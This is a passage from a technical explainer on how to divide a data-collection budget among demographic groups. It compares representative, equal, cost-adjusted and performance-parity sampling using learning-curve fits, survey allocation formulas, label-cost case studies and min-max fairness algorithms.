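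The exact position of the minimum deserves little attention because it shifts with the model and the error measure. When Rolf and colleagues varied these on Goodreads, the best share of history reviews stayed close to the population share but was sometimes above it and sometimes below. Losses near the extremes also tended to be worse when the model's inputs included each example's group, probably because it then fitted group-specific patterns to very few examples.

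### Can reweighting make up for a poor mix?

A builder who already has a badly mixed dataset might try to fix it during training. Rolf and colleagues tested two ways to do this. *Importance weighting*, the reweighting described earlier, corrects for the gap between a group's share of the data and its share of the population. *Group-robust training* adjusts the model to reduce the highest group error instead of the average error.

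Importance weighting and group-robust training both helped most on the image tasks when one group was very scarce. Group-robust training reduced the groups' errors more than importance weighting did. It sometimes reduced population error too, for instance when more than 70% of the CIFAR-4 images showed animals. Only importance weighting was tested on the other three datasets. It had little effect on Mooc and Adult and made the results on Goodreads worse. Both methods helped less once the data had a good mix of groups, and neither was a full substitute for a good mix.

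One of their proofs helps explain this. Many combinations of weights and group shares can represent the same target population, but some give much noisier estimates of the model's error on it. The least noisy combination gives each group a weight inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its errors. If errors vary equally in every group, the weights should be equal, and the builder should match the target population by collecting the right mix of data instead of reweighting. Under that assumption, giving more weight to the group that is 20% of the population but only 2% of the dataset corrects the average, but the variance of the estimate is about 2.7 times what a representative sample of the same size would give.

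### How reliable are the fitted curves?

To use the formula on a real task, a builder has to estimate its parameters. Rolf and colleagues did this with 1,240 training runs for each dataset. The fitted curves followed the general pattern of the errors, but many of the parameter estimates were very uncertain. For fantasy reviews, the estimate of $\sigma$ was 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.69. For animal photos, the estimate of $\tau$ was practically zero, with a standard deviation of 1.8 million. Removing demographic information from the Mooc model changed the estimate of the less educated group's exponent $p$ from 0.14 to 1.0.

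The exponents also differed between groups, which breaks the assumption behind the simple formula for the best mix. In the Adult data, $p$ was 0.02 for women and 0.21 for men. Even small differences can matter, as in CIFAR-4, where the fitted exponents were 0.47 for animals and 0.54 for vehicles. If both were 0.5, the fitted values of $\sigma$ would put the best share of animals at about 23%. Using the separate exponents raises this to about 28% for 10,000 images, or 26% for 1,000, so the best mix also depends on the budget. These figures illustrate how sensitive the best mix is to the exponents and are not meant as targets.

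*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* repeated the fitting procedure on chest X-rays in 2025, with even less stable results. For one of the sexes, the estimate of $\tau$ was 3,137 with a standard deviation of 13,746. The paper attributes this to some groups gaining nothing from more of their own examples, which leaves no curve to fit. It therefore used straight lines to measure how strongly each group's error responds to its share of the data. Straight lines are a sensible way to find out whether the mix matters, but they can't replace the power law for choosing a mix. They have no diminishing returns, so minimising their average always leads to an extreme mix (or a tie), even though real models do worst at the extremes.

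It is also unclear how to model performance as a function of both the number of examples and the groups they come from, as *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (2025) notes. The model in that paper assumes that a group benefits only from its own data, which amounts to setting $\tau$ to zero. Rolf and colleagues allow for help from other groups but assume that all outside data are equally useful and never harmful. That assumption failed when removing one large study of skin lesions improved their model's results on the other studies. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* advises against precise recommendations, such as a 35/65 split between women and men, because confounding, noise and differences in how informative the examples are would probably make them unreliable.

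## Why do fixed rules fall short when labels cost more for some groups?

The formula for the best mix in the previous section assumes that every label costs the same. When prices differ, a fixed rule still requires the same proportion of labels from the expensive group, so the budget buys fewer labels than it could. The rule also doesn't account for how much each dollar improves the model, so much of the budget may go to a group where it helps less than it would elsewhere.

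### The condition for the best allocation

At equal prices, the best mix makes one more label equally useful in every sampled group. When prices differ, the last dollar spent on each sampled group must add the same utility:

$$\frac{1}{c_j}\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial n_j} = \lambda \quad \text{for every group } j \text{ with } n_j > 0.$$

The derivative is the utility gained from one more example of group $j$, including its effect on the other groups. Dividing it by the price gives the gain per dollar. If the builder buys nothing from a group, even the first dollar spent there must add at most $\lambda$.

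Equal sampling fails this test in the satellite case. With 200 images from each country, one more image from either Country 1 or Country 3 would add 0.050 to the sum of the four scores. But an image from Country 3 costs 2 dollars, so a dollar adds only 0.025 there, compared with 0.050 in Country 1. Moving a dollar from Country 3 to Country 1 would double what it adds, but a builder who looks only at the gain per image would see no reason to move it.

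### How much of the shortfall comes from price?

To isolate the effect of price, we can set Country 3's price to 1 dollar and change nothing else. The averages below follow from the learning curves of Cai and colleagues.

| Strategy | Average if Country 3 costs $1 | Shortfall | Average if Country 3 costs $2 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average | 21.65 | – | 21.41 | – |
| Equal | 21.02 | 3% | 18.80 | 12% |
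| Representative | 20.90 | 3% | 18.44 | 14% |
| Performance parity | 20.19 | 7% | 18.80 | 12% |

When all prices are equal, the best allocation is 333 images from each of Countries 1, 3 and 4. The average under equal sampling is within 3% of the best, and falls short only because equal sampling buys 250 images from Country 2, where local images help least. Doubling Country 3's price raises the shortfall to 12%, so price accounts for about three quarters of it. The increase lowers the average under equal sampling by 11% but the best average by only about 1%, since the builder can buy more from other countries.

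Of the two problems, the smaller dataset accounts for most of the 12%. Equal sampling buys 800 images, while the best allocation buys 1,000. With 1,000 images in the same proportions, equal sampling would average 21.02, which would close 2.2 of the 2.6 points between them. The other 0.4 points come from choosing better countries for those 1,000 images. Dataset size isn't always the main problem. In the fern survey described below, a fixed rule buys the most observations but gives the worst estimate.

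### Why does Country 3 drop out so suddenly?

The best allocation is very sensitive to the price of images from Country 3. It includes 333 of them when all prices are equal, about 200 when they cost 5% more than the others, about 90 at 10% more, and none at about 15% more. Few builders know their prices that precisely, let alone their learning curves.

The 15% threshold comes from the condition above. Suppose the builder buys only from Countries 1 and 4. A first image from Country 3 would then add 0.0493 to the sum of the scores, and another image from Country 1 would add 0.0428. The ratio is 1.15, so the Country 3 image is worth buying only if it costs less than $1.15.

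Transfer is one reason for the sharp switch. Without any local images, Country 3 already has 300 effective images from the other countries, so its first local image comes where the curve has already flattened. If foreign images were worthless, Country 3 would start from zero, where a square-root curve is infinitely steep, and the builder would always buy at least a few images there. A 15% price rise would then reduce its allocation from 286 images to 224.

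The result also depends on the linear utility, which gives a point lost in Country 3 the same weight as a point gained in Country 1, however far behind Country 3 has fallen. If the builder instead maximised the sum of the logarithms of the scores, Country 3 would drop out only when its images cost about 31% more than the others.

Missing this switch lowers the average score only slightly. At a 15% premium, a builder who collected equal numbers from Countries 1, 3 and 4 could afford 317 images from each. The average would be 21.1, only 1.3% below the best, and Country 3 would score 22.5 instead of 17.3. So when the price difference is small, the builder can keep the expensive country in the dataset with little loss in the average. At larger price differences the loss grows, and whether to accept it is partly an ethical question.

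### The same problem in survey sampling

In 1934 Neyman showed how to divide a sample of fixed size between *strata*, the survey term for groups, to estimate a population total as precisely as possible. His rule gives more of the sample to larger and more varied strata, in proportion to $N_h S_h$, where $N_h$ is the number of units in stratum $h$ and $S_h$ is the standard deviation of the measurements within it.

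As Wright (2016) points out in *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms*, Neyman's formula implicitly assumes that every observation costs the same. If an observation from stratum $h$ costs $c_h$, the best sample sizes are

$$n_h \propto \frac{N_h S_h}{\sqrt{c_h}}.$$

Because the optimal allocation divides by the square root of the cost per observation, a stratum whose observations cost four times as much gets half as many as it otherwise would, relative to the others. Representative sampling is optimal if all strata have the same cost per observation and standard deviation, or if the differences in cost and standard deviation cancel out.

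*Optimum Allocation*, a set of lecture notes, applies the formula to a survey of sword ferns. The site has 30 squares of forest and 87 of prairie. In an earlier sample, the amount of fern varied far more in the forest, with a standard deviation of 149 grams per square metre against 17 in the prairie. In the notes' hypothetical budget, a forest square costs 4 to survey, a prairie square costs 1, and 80 is left after overheads. The table shows the sample this would buy under each of four rules and the error bound (two standard errors) on the estimated average, worked out from the notes' formulas.

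| Rule | Forest squares | Prairie squares | Total | Error bound (g/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 11.6 | 33.6 | 45.2 | 17.9 |
| Equal | 16.0 | 16.0 | 32.0 | 14.2 |
| Neyman, ignoring costs | 18.5 | 6.0 | 24.5 | 14.7 |
| Neyman, adjusted for costs | 17.2 | 11.2 | 28.4 | 13.9 |

Representative sampling yields the most observations but the least precise estimate, because too much of the budget goes to prairie squares that hardly differ from one another. Equal sampling comes close to the best result only because the best forest share, about 60%, happens to be close to half. Neyman's original formula does slightly worse than equal sampling here because it allocates too much money to the expensive forest.

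The last-dollar condition is less reliable for very small budgets because observations can't be bought in fractions. Wright gives an example of dividing 55 dollars among three strata whose observations cost 9, 4 and 1 dollars. One of his methods starts with one observation from each stratum, then repeatedly adds the affordable observation that reduces the variance most. It ends with 4, 4 and 3 observations. Choosing by variance reduction *per dollar* instead would give 3, 5 and 8, with about 7% higher variance, because too little money would be left for a fourth 9-dollar observation by the time one ranked highest. The condition is a good guide for hundreds of labels, but for a dozen it is better to compare the possible combinations.

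### Adding prices to the power law

The survey formula doesn't carry over directly to training data. A survey combines its strata into a single estimate, whose variance weights each stratum by the square of its size. The average error of separately trained models weights each group by its size, unsquared, which gives small groups relatively more weight.

For separately trained models, we can add prices to the power law that Rolf and colleagues use. Dividing each group's gain from one more label by its price, $c_g$, and setting the results equal gives

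$$n_g \propto \left(\frac{\gamma_g\,\sigma_g^2}{c_g}\right)^{1/(p+1)}.$$

The table uses the earlier example, in which the minority is 20% of the population, the groups are equally hard to learn and $p$ is 0.5. Each majority label costs 1 dollar and the budget is 1,000 dollars. The last three columns show how far each rule's population error exceeds the lowest possible error.

| Price of a minority label | Best minority share of labels | Representative | Equal sampling | Equal spending |
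|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 28% | 2% | 7% | 7% |
| $2 | 20% | 0% | 18% | 4% |
| $4 | 14% | 2% | 34% | 2% |

At 2 dollars, the best share for the minority equals its share of the population, so representative sampling happens to be optimal. If $p$ were 1, the two shares would match at 4 dollars. Representative sampling does well throughout this table because the extra cost of minority labels offsets the reason for oversampling the minority. If the *majority's* labels cost four times as much instead, equal sampling would be optimal and representative sampling would have about 11% more error than necessary.

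*Equal spending* gives every group the same amount of money, so $n_g = B/(K c_g)$. When minority labels cost 4 dollars, equal spending buys 125 minority labels and 500 majority labels, while equal sampling buys 200 of each. Equal spending responds to price, which helps here, but it ignores a group's size and difficulty. At 4 dollars it matches representative sampling, but this is another coincidence. The minority group is a quarter of the majority's size and its labels cost four times as much, so representative sampling also spends the same amount on each group.

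When labels from one group become more expensive, the best allocation can buy fewer of them and still spend more on that group. As the price of a minority label rises from 1 to 4 dollars, the minority's best allocation falls from 284 labels to 97, but the money spent on them rises from 284 dollars to 386. The minority's error still increases from 5.9% to 10.2%, while the majority's increases only from 3.7% to 4.0%.

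This result depends on the shape of the learning curve. When error falls with the square root of the number of labels, as it does here, doubling a group's price should cut its labels by 37% relative to the other groups. In the four-country example, the *score* rises with the square root of the number of images. Without transfer, doubling a country's price there should cut its images by 75% relative to the others, so the builder would also spend less on that country. A builder who knows every price but not the curves can't tell how much a price difference should change the allocation.

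### When the builder can't choose the group in advance

The formulas so far assume that the builder can order a label from a chosen group. In practice, the builder may have to choose a source, such as a clinic, and learn each person's group only after paying. Harding and colleagues study this problem. In their clinic example, the researcher learns whether a patient is physically active from a questionnaire after the measurement.

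Their plan maximises the size of the equally precise matched sample, which they call the *effective sample size*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \left(\sum_z \frac{q_z^2}{n_z}\right)^{-1}.$$

$q_z$ is group $z$'s share of the target population, and $n_z$ is the expected number of people sampled from that group under the plan. The effective sample size can't exceed the actual sample size, and equals it only when the sample's group proportions match the target population's. If both clinics charged the same price, the researcher would therefore get the largest effective sample size by matching the state's group proportions.

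When prices differ, matching is no longer optimal. In a matched sample, one more active person adds as much information as one more inactive person. The urban clinic charges half as much, so moving the first dollar there gains twice as much information as it loses. This advantage shrinks as active people become over-represented, and the best plan stops at 152 urban patients. By the same formula, the best plan's 6% lead over the matched plan would grow to about 15% if the rural clinic charged 3 dollars and 38% if it charged 4. At 4 dollars, the best plan would use only the urban clinic, even though its patients are unrepresentative.

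These gains depend on weighting the separate group averages, as described earlier. About 40% of the patients in the original best plan are active, so a plain average would be biased. The weighted average, which statisticians call the *post-stratified estimator*, removes this bias.

Harding and colleagues prove that this combination of plan and estimator is *minimax-optimal*, meaning that its worst-case error is the lowest possible for the budget. No method can guarantee an expected squared error much below $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance allowed within any group and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the largest effective sample size possible within the budget. Their method reaches this limit, apart from terms that become negligible as the budget grows. To guard against the worst case, however, it treats every group as equally variable. Someone who knew that body mass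 index varied more among inactive people could get a lower error by using that fact, as Neyman's formula does.

The proof also assumes that people in the same group are alike wherever they come from. If active people at the urban clinic were lighter than active people elsewhere, measuring more of them would not remove the bias. The group shares at each source must be known too, though if they are off by 1% of their value, the error rises by at most about 6%.

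The guarantee is weaker for training a model. The method uses the same sampling plan and reweights the training examples to match the target population. For yes-or-no classification, Harding and colleagues prove a limit on what any method can achieve, as well as guarantees for their own. Their best guarantee and the limit both depend on the effective sample size, but they differ by a factor of $\sqrt{K/q_{\min}}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $K$ is the number of groups and $q_{\min}$ is the smallest group's share of the population. This factor is about 2.8 for the two groups in the clinic example, but about 45 for twenty groups if the smallest is 1% of the population. Harding and colleagues suspect that a better proof would remove it.

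Harding and colleagues also ran simulations against four simpler plans: equal numbers from every source, equal spending on every source, the closest possible match to the target, and a mixture of the last two. In classification with a budget of 500 dollars, their plan's error rate was about 2 percentage points above the best achievable, compared with more than 20 points for equal numbers and for the closest match. This probably overstates what most builders would gain, because prices differed by a factor of 200 in one set of simulated sources, which was designed to show off their approach, and by a factor of 10 in the other.

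### How much do prices differ in practice?

Tae and Whang measured much smaller differences for face photos. They based cost on the time needed to find a photo and set it at 1 for Black men, whose photos were the quickest to find. The other seven combinations of race and gender cost between 1.1 and 1.5. With $p$ at 0.5, a cost of 1.5 would reduce a group's best number of labels by about a quarter relative to a group that costs 1. The pay per photo was the same for every group, so a builder limited only by money would have no reason to adjust the allocation.

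The gap can be much larger for speech data. In *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*, Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025) timed ten people correcting a speech recogniser's draft transcripts of Bambara, a language of Mali. Correcting a draft ought to be easier than transcribing from scratch, but the team needed 36 hours of labour per hour of audio, and produced 53.6 hours of transcribed speech over 25 working days. Three of the transcribers also worked under observation in an office, without the power cuts and poor internet connections common in Malian homes, and needed about 30 hours per hour of audio.

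Transcribing an hour of English audio typically takes 3 to 6 hours, so Bambara needs between 5 and 12 times as much labour. The English figure is less reliable because it comes from transcription companies' websites. Diarra and colleagues also cite a review in which manual English transcription could take 14 hours, which would reduce the ratio to little more than 2. They say Bambara transcription is slow because Bambara speakers rarely read or write the language. All the transcribers who answered a survey had university degrees, but two thirds had studied written Bambara for less than three years.

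Suppose a builder has 1,000 hours of labour to divide between the two languages, and each hour of audio takes 4.5 hours of labour in English and 36 in Bambara. Equal sampling gives about 25 hours of audio in each language, and Bambara takes 89% of the labour. Dividing the labour equally gives 111 hours of English audio and 14 of Bambara. Both rules could be described as equal treatment, but the second gives more than four times as much English audio as the first. The ratio of costs in dollars would also depend on wages in each country.

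The cost of labelling a group's data also depends on how the builder organises the work. An earlier Bambara project, which used different software, needed an estimated 60 hours of work per hour of audio. In the 2025 study, the fastest transcriber completed about three times as many segments per hour as the slowest. Before buying less Bambara data, it would be worth checking whether better tools or training could lower the cost.

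In medical research, the expensive step is often finding participants. Jacobson, Molina-Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Incentives to Increase Diversity of Older Participants*, sent invitations to 44,844 patients of a Californian county health system, asking them to join an online registry for memory research. A third of the patients received only a message, with no offer of payment. This is how many of them joined:

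| Group | Invited | Enrolled | Invitations per person enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4,036 | 56 | 72 |
| Black | 2,014 | 16 | 126 |
| Hispanic | 3,782 | 24 | 158 |
| Asian | 3,174 | 8 | 397 |

Enrolling an Asian patient took about five and a half times as many invitations as enrolling a White patient, although this ratio is very uncertain because only eight Asian patients enrolled. Assuming a text costs 5 cents and an email nothing, the 397 invitations needed per Asian enrollee would cost less than 20 dollars. The number of patients available to invite was a tighter limit. At the same rate, messaging all 9,526 Asian patients in the study would have enrolled about 24.

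Offering more money didn't clearly solve this. A 25-dollar gift card raised enrolment by about 40% overall, but it also raised the cost per person enrolled from 2.56 dollars to 26.87. Jacobson and colleagues found a clear increase only among White patients. The estimated effect was close to zero for Black and Hispanic patients and too imprecise to interpret for Asian patients. A single price per label can't describe a group in which paying more may not produce more participants. Tae and Whang allow for part of the problem by letting a group's price rise from one batch to the next as its examples become scarcer. The last-dollar condition should then use the price of the next label, which may be well above the average price so far.

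Data from some groups can also take longer to collect. *Examining recruitment differences by race, ethnicity, and age to a decentralized trial* describes a trial of an online programme for breast cancer survivors that enrolled 201 people in its first five months, about four times faster than planned. Of these, 172 were non-Hispanic White and 25 were known to belong to other groups, or about 34 and 5 a month. Part of the gap arose because clinics with more diverse patients took longer to set up and so started later. The trial then closed enrolment to non-Hispanic White survivors, and staff began checking patients' race and ethnicity before inviting them to apply. A builder who wanted equal numbers from the start would have had to wait for the slower group or turn away most of the volunteers.

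## What happens when new data always go to the worst-served group?

Performance parity sampling usually improves performance for the worst-served group, sometimes as much as the budget allows. But a group's current score doesn't show how much another label would help it. If the worst-served group has already gained almost everything it can from more data, the builder may keep paying for labels that do little while other groups could still improve a lot.

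### Min-max fairness and parity

A builder who follows this rule could have either of two aims. *Parity* means that the model performs equally well for every group. *Min-max fairness* means that the worst-off performance is as good as possible. In terms of error, a min-max fair model is one that achieves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \text{error}_g(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. As Abernethy et al. point out, this aim justifies worse results for one group only if they make the worst-off group's results better. A builder who insists on parity may have to make the model worse for some groups without helping anyone, which writers on law and ethics call *levelling down*.

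In the earlier example from Cai and colleagues, a large enough penalty for inequality made scores of (1, 1, 1) preferable to (2, 3, 4). Suppose the builder adds up the scores and subtracts a penalty of $b$ for each point of distance from the average score:

$$U = \sum_k \left( M_k - b\,|M_k - \overline{M}| \right).$$

The equal scores have a utility of 3, whatever the penalty. The unequal scores add up to 9, and their distances from the average add up to 2, so their utility is $9 - 2b$. The builder prefers the equal scores only if $b$ is more than 3. A min-max builder compares only the lowest scores, 1 and 2, and chooses (2, 3, 4).

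Min-max fairness also has an awkward consequence. A builder who follows it would choose group scores of (2, 2, 2) over (1.9, 10, 10), because no gain for the better-served groups can make up for any loss to the worst-served one.

### When do the two aims coincide?

They coincided in the four-country example, where the parity allocation also gave the worst-off country its best possible score. Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, prove that this happens under two conditions, for a single model trained on a mix of groups:

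- Each group's error changes smoothly with the mix, and always falls when the group's share of the data rises.
- The best model for any one group makes more errors on every other group than on that one.

Exactly one mix then gives every group the same error, and it is also the min-max mix. If the errors were unequal, the builder could lower the highest one by moving a little data from the group with the lowest error to the group with the highest.

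The condition about each group's best model fails when one group is much harder to predict than another. Suppose the best possible model for older patients is wrong about 20% of them but only 10% of younger patients. No model can get below 20% error for older patients, so parity requires at least doubling the error for younger ones.

Abernethy et al. report that this condition never held in their experiments, and they explain why it should often fail. If a min-max model leaves a single group with the highest error, that group must already have the lowest error any available model can give it. Otherwise, a small change in that group's favour would give a better min-max model. Parity then requires levelling down, which means raising the other groups' errors. Their evidence comes from only a few datasets and mostly simple models, but it suggests that builders shouldn't expect minimising the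 highest group error to produce parity.

### How the algorithm works

The loop described at the start retrains the model after every batch. Abernethy et al. use a version that takes less computation, adjusting the model slightly after each example. It requires a source of fresh labelled examples from every group and a *comparison set*, a fixed labelled sample from each group for measuring the model's *loss*. The loss is the quantity that training is meant to reduce, such as log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

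1. Start with any allowed setting of the model's parameters.
2. Calculate the model's average loss on each group's comparison set.
3. Draw one fresh example from the group with the highest loss.
4. Move the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on that example.
5. Go back to step 2. After $T$ rounds, average all the parameter settings along the way and use the result as the final model.

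Their theorem says that the worst-off group's expected loss is at most

$$\text{the lowest possible worst-off loss} + \frac{WL}{\sqrt{T}} + 2R.$$

$W$ is the largest distance the parameters could move from their starting point, and $L$ bounds how steeply any group's loss can change. $R$ bounds the difference between a group's loss on the comparison set and its true loss. It depends mainly on the smallest group's comparison set, so extra training steps can't make up for a comparison set that is too small.

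The proof combines three facts. Every example comes from the group that currently has the highest loss, so the average loss on these examples reflects the highest group loss throughout the run. Updating the model in small steps that reduce the loss keeps this average close to the best fixed model's average loss on the same examples. And that fixed model's average loss over any mix of groups can't be higher than its loss on its worst group.

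The theorem assumes that the loss is *convex*, or bowl-shaped, so that downhill steps can't get stuck in a dip above the lowest point. Linear and logistic regression meet this condition, but neural networks generally don't. The theorem also assumes that the examples are new. If the builder reuses old ones, a similar guarantee holds, but only for the loss on the data already collected.

The $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate is slow. Each step uses one new label, so halving this part of the bound takes four times as many labels. If $WL$ were 10, the bound on excess loss would be 0.32 after 1,000 labels and 0.10 after 10,000. The log losses in the experiments below are about 0.4 to 0.65, so a bound of 0.32 would be a weak guarantee, although the algorithm may do much better in practice. Abernethy et al. also give a version whose excess loss falls faster, in proportion to $1/T$, but it reweights existing data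 rather than selecting new data to collect.

### What happened in the experiments?

Abernethy et al. tested the algorithm by drawing examples from existing datasets. One dataset contains 1,885 people's answers to a survey on drug use, which the model uses to predict whether someone has used cannabis in the last decade. The final model misclassified 29.7% of people in the UK, 16.3% in the US and 22.2% elsewhere. Two earlier min-max methods had almost the same losses, so the remaining gap between groups is probably due more to the task and the type of model than to a fault in the algorithm.

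The worst-off group's loss was lower than under ordinary training, and the other groups' losses were higher. The paper shows these differences only in graphs, so their size is hard to tell. The model was trained and tested on the same people, so the results show that the algorithm finds the min-max solution for a dataset, but not how well the model works for anyone else.

A larger test used 101,766 hospital records to predict whether patients would be readmitted, with a third held back for testing. Error rates on the held-back records ranged from 32.0% for patients under 50 to 36.5% for those in their seventies, close to the rates on the training data. For the two oldest groups, both loss and error were lower than under ordinary training. A small neural network also did better for the worst-off group, although the theorem doesn't cover it.

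On the drug survey, a comparison set of only 20 people per group gave almost the same final losses as using everyone, with far less computation. This may not work when the groups have similar error rates. With 20 examples, an error rate of 30% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the wrong group could easily look worst by chance.

Which group is worst served can also depend on the measure. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the reweighting version soon put all its weight on African-American defendants, who had the highest log loss in the final model (0.620, against 0.616 for white defendants). But white defendants had the higher error rate, 33.7% against 33.1%. Abernethy et al. also warn that if the arrests used as labels reflect biased policing, a model that predicts them more accurately for every group will reproduce that bias.

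### Why uncertainty calls for extra exploration

A builder who always trusts the current measurements can keep overlooking a poorly served group. Suppose a group is hard to predict, but the few examples in its comparison set happen to be easy. The group looks well served, so the builder buys no more of its data and never discovers the mistake.

Shekhar and colleagues deal with this by ranking groups by how high their loss could plausibly be. Bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose between options with unknown payoffs, use the same principle, called *optimism*. In the practical version, group $g$'s rank depends on

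$$\text{measured loss}_g + \frac{c_0}{\sqrt{N_g}},$$

where $N_g$ is the number of examples collected from the group and $c_0$ controls how much uncertainty counts. Suppose $c_0$ is 1, and the measured error is 18% for group A, from 400 examples, and 12% for group B, from 25. Adding the margins gives 23% for A and 32% for B, so the builder samples B. If B's measured error stays at 12%, the builder returns to A once B has about 83 examples.

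The theoretical version starts with two examples from each group and draws two more from the chosen group in every round. One goes into the training data and the other into the comparison set, so half the labels are used for measurement. The builder also samples any group whose count has fallen below a slowly rising minimum.

In a simulation with two groups, the best mix took about 23% of the data from the easier group. Over 100 runs, the optimistic method moved towards this share, but the strategy of always sampling the group with the highest measured loss often got stuck at the wrong share. On real datasets, exploration mattered less. The table shows the worst-off group's accuracy under each strategy.

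| Dataset and groups | Optimistic | Highest measured loss | Equal sampling | Dataset's own mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace: gender from face photos, five ethnic groups | 94.6% | 94.6% | 91.9% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST: five pairs of clothing types | 93.6% | 92.4% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10: five pairs of animals or vehicles | 74.3% | 74.2% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Adult: income, four groups by race and sex | 80.1% | 80.0% | 79.8% | 79.7% |
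| German: credit risk, men and women | 72.1% | 71.3% | 71.6% | 71.5% |

Both adaptive strategies clearly beat equal sampling on the three image datasets, by 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points. Most of this gain came from reacting to the groups' losses, since optimism added at most 1.2 points. Optimism also made the results on face photos more consistent, reducing the standard deviation between runs from 1.2 points to 0.3. The differences on the German data were much smaller than the variation between runs, which was over 3 points.

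Shekhar and colleagues prove that, under conditions that include the two for parity, the optimistic method's excess error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for many common classifiers, where $n$ is the number of labels. They also prove a *lower bound*, meaning that no sampling strategy can have a faster rate in general. The proof uses two problems that differ only in which of two groups is slightly harder. The harder group should get more than half the data, but if the difference in difficulty is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, then $n$ labels aren't enough to tell reliably which group that is. Any strategy will therefore divide the data badly in at least one of the two problems.

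### When more data can't close the gap

On the Adult data, every strategy approached an accuracy of about 80% for white men, the worst-off group. This is close to the best that logistic regression can do even when it only has to fit that group. The adaptive strategies kept sampling mainly from white men anyway, with little effect.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to understand such cases. They split each group's expected error into three parts:

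$$\text{error}_g = \text{noise}_g + \text{bias}_g + \text{variance}_g.$$

*Noise* is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the available inputs. *Bias* is the error that arises because the type of model can't match that predictor, even when its predictions are averaged over many training sets. *Variance* is the error that comes from the particular training set used. For yes-or-no predictions, variance can reduce the error where the typical prediction is wrong. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) uses the same kind of split for image classifiers.

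More labels mainly reduce variance. Reducing bias takes a more flexible model, and reducing noise takes new input variables. In the error formula of Rolf and colleagues, noise and lasting bias make up $\delta_g$, the part of group $g$'s error that remains however much data the builder collects. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups have different noise levels, no model can give them equal expected error unless the builder adds information or accepts extra bias or variance.

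Suppose groups A and B have separate models. Noise is 15% for A and 5% for B, bias is 1% for both, and variance is $100/\sqrt{n_g}$ percentage points for a group with $n_g$ labels. With 100 labels each, the errors are 26% for A and 16% for B. The builder has the budget for 1,800 more labels. Performance parity sampling gives them all to A, because A's noise and bias keep its error above B's 16% however many labels it gets. A's error falls to 18.3% and B's stays at 16%. Equal sampling would give each group 1,000 labels in total, with errors of 19.2% for A and 9.2% for B. Performance parity sampling therefore leaves A's error 0.9 points lower than equal sampling would, and B's 6.8 points higher.

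By the min-max standard, this is still the right allocation, because A's error is as low as the budget allows. A builder who chooses it must value a one-point drop in A's error about eight times as much as the same drop in B's. This trade-off gets worse with every batch. After the 1,800 labels, another 100 would lower A's error by 0.06 points or B's by 2.9. A new variable that cut A's noise from 15% to 10% would lower A's error more than any number of labels could. The parity rule also doesn't account for prices, so the allocation would be the same if A's labels cost ten times as much as B's.

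If the worst-off group has stopped improving, extra labels for it are wasted even by the min-max standard. Shekhar and colleagues simulated this case and tested adding a term to the ranking that favours groups whose accuracy has been rising. With the added term, the worst-off group did about as well as before, and the other group's accuracy was 4 points higher. In the genetic simulation by Cai and colleagues, data likewise kept going to the group that gained less from it under the parity rule.

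### Is the gap due to noise or too little data?

Chen and colleagues looked for the causes of gaps between groups in three datasets. When they trained random forests on one of these, the Adult data, the overall error was about 8.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Using one method, they estimated the noise at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women, which suggests that much of this gap would remain with more data.

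The noise estimates are unreliable. Another method put the noise for men at no more than 4%, which contradicts the first method's estimate. All the methods gave higher figures for men, so the direction of the difference is more believable than its size. Variance is easier to estimate, because the builder can retrain the model on random subsets of the data and see how much its predictions change.

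More data did narrow another gap, in how often the model wrongly classified high earners as low earners. It did so for 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced this kind of gap by 40%, and the fitted curves suggest that about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. Women were worse served on this measure, but men had the higher overall error, so which group received new data under the parity rule would depend on the measure the builder chose.

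Some of the gap may come from missing variables. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories, since the existing variables may explain pay better for male managers than for female managers.

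A second model predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients made up only 3.4% of the total but had the lowest error of five ethnic groups, lower than white patients, who made up 71%. A group's small share of the data is therefore a poor guide to whether the model serves it worst. Some gaps between groups shrank as the training set grew.

Book reviews gave the most encouraging result for targeted collection. A model that predicted ratings from the text had a squared error of 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. Chen and colleagues estimate that collecting more reviews of the less represented gender might remove this gap. Always collecting data for the worst-served group could work well here, at least until more reviews barely reduced that group's error.

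### Blending in the whole population

Abernethy et al. acknowledge that min-max training can concentrate on one hard group and leave every other group worse off. To counter this, they blend each group's data with data from the whole population. In practice, the builder draws each new example from the whole population with probability $p$ and from the worst-off group otherwise.

Each group's blended loss is $(1-p)$ times its own loss plus $p$ times the population's loss. The population part is the same for every group, so the builder is now minimising

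$$(1-p) \times \text{worst-off loss} + p \times \text{population loss}.$$

Setting $p$ to 0 gives the min-max aim, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary training for the best average. Any $p$ above 0 can leave the worst-off group with a higher loss than necessary. The table applies the coin flip to groups A and B, assuming each is half the population.

| Strategy | Labels for A, B | Error for A | Error for B |
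|---|---|---|---|
| Always the worst-off group ($p = 0$) | 1,900, 100 | 18.3% | 16.0% |
| Blend with $p = 0.2$ | 1,720, 280 | 18.4% | 12.0% |
| Blend with $p = 0.5$ | 1,450, 550 | 18.6% | 10.3% |
| Whole population ($p = 1$) | 1,000, 1,000 | 19.2% | 9.2% |

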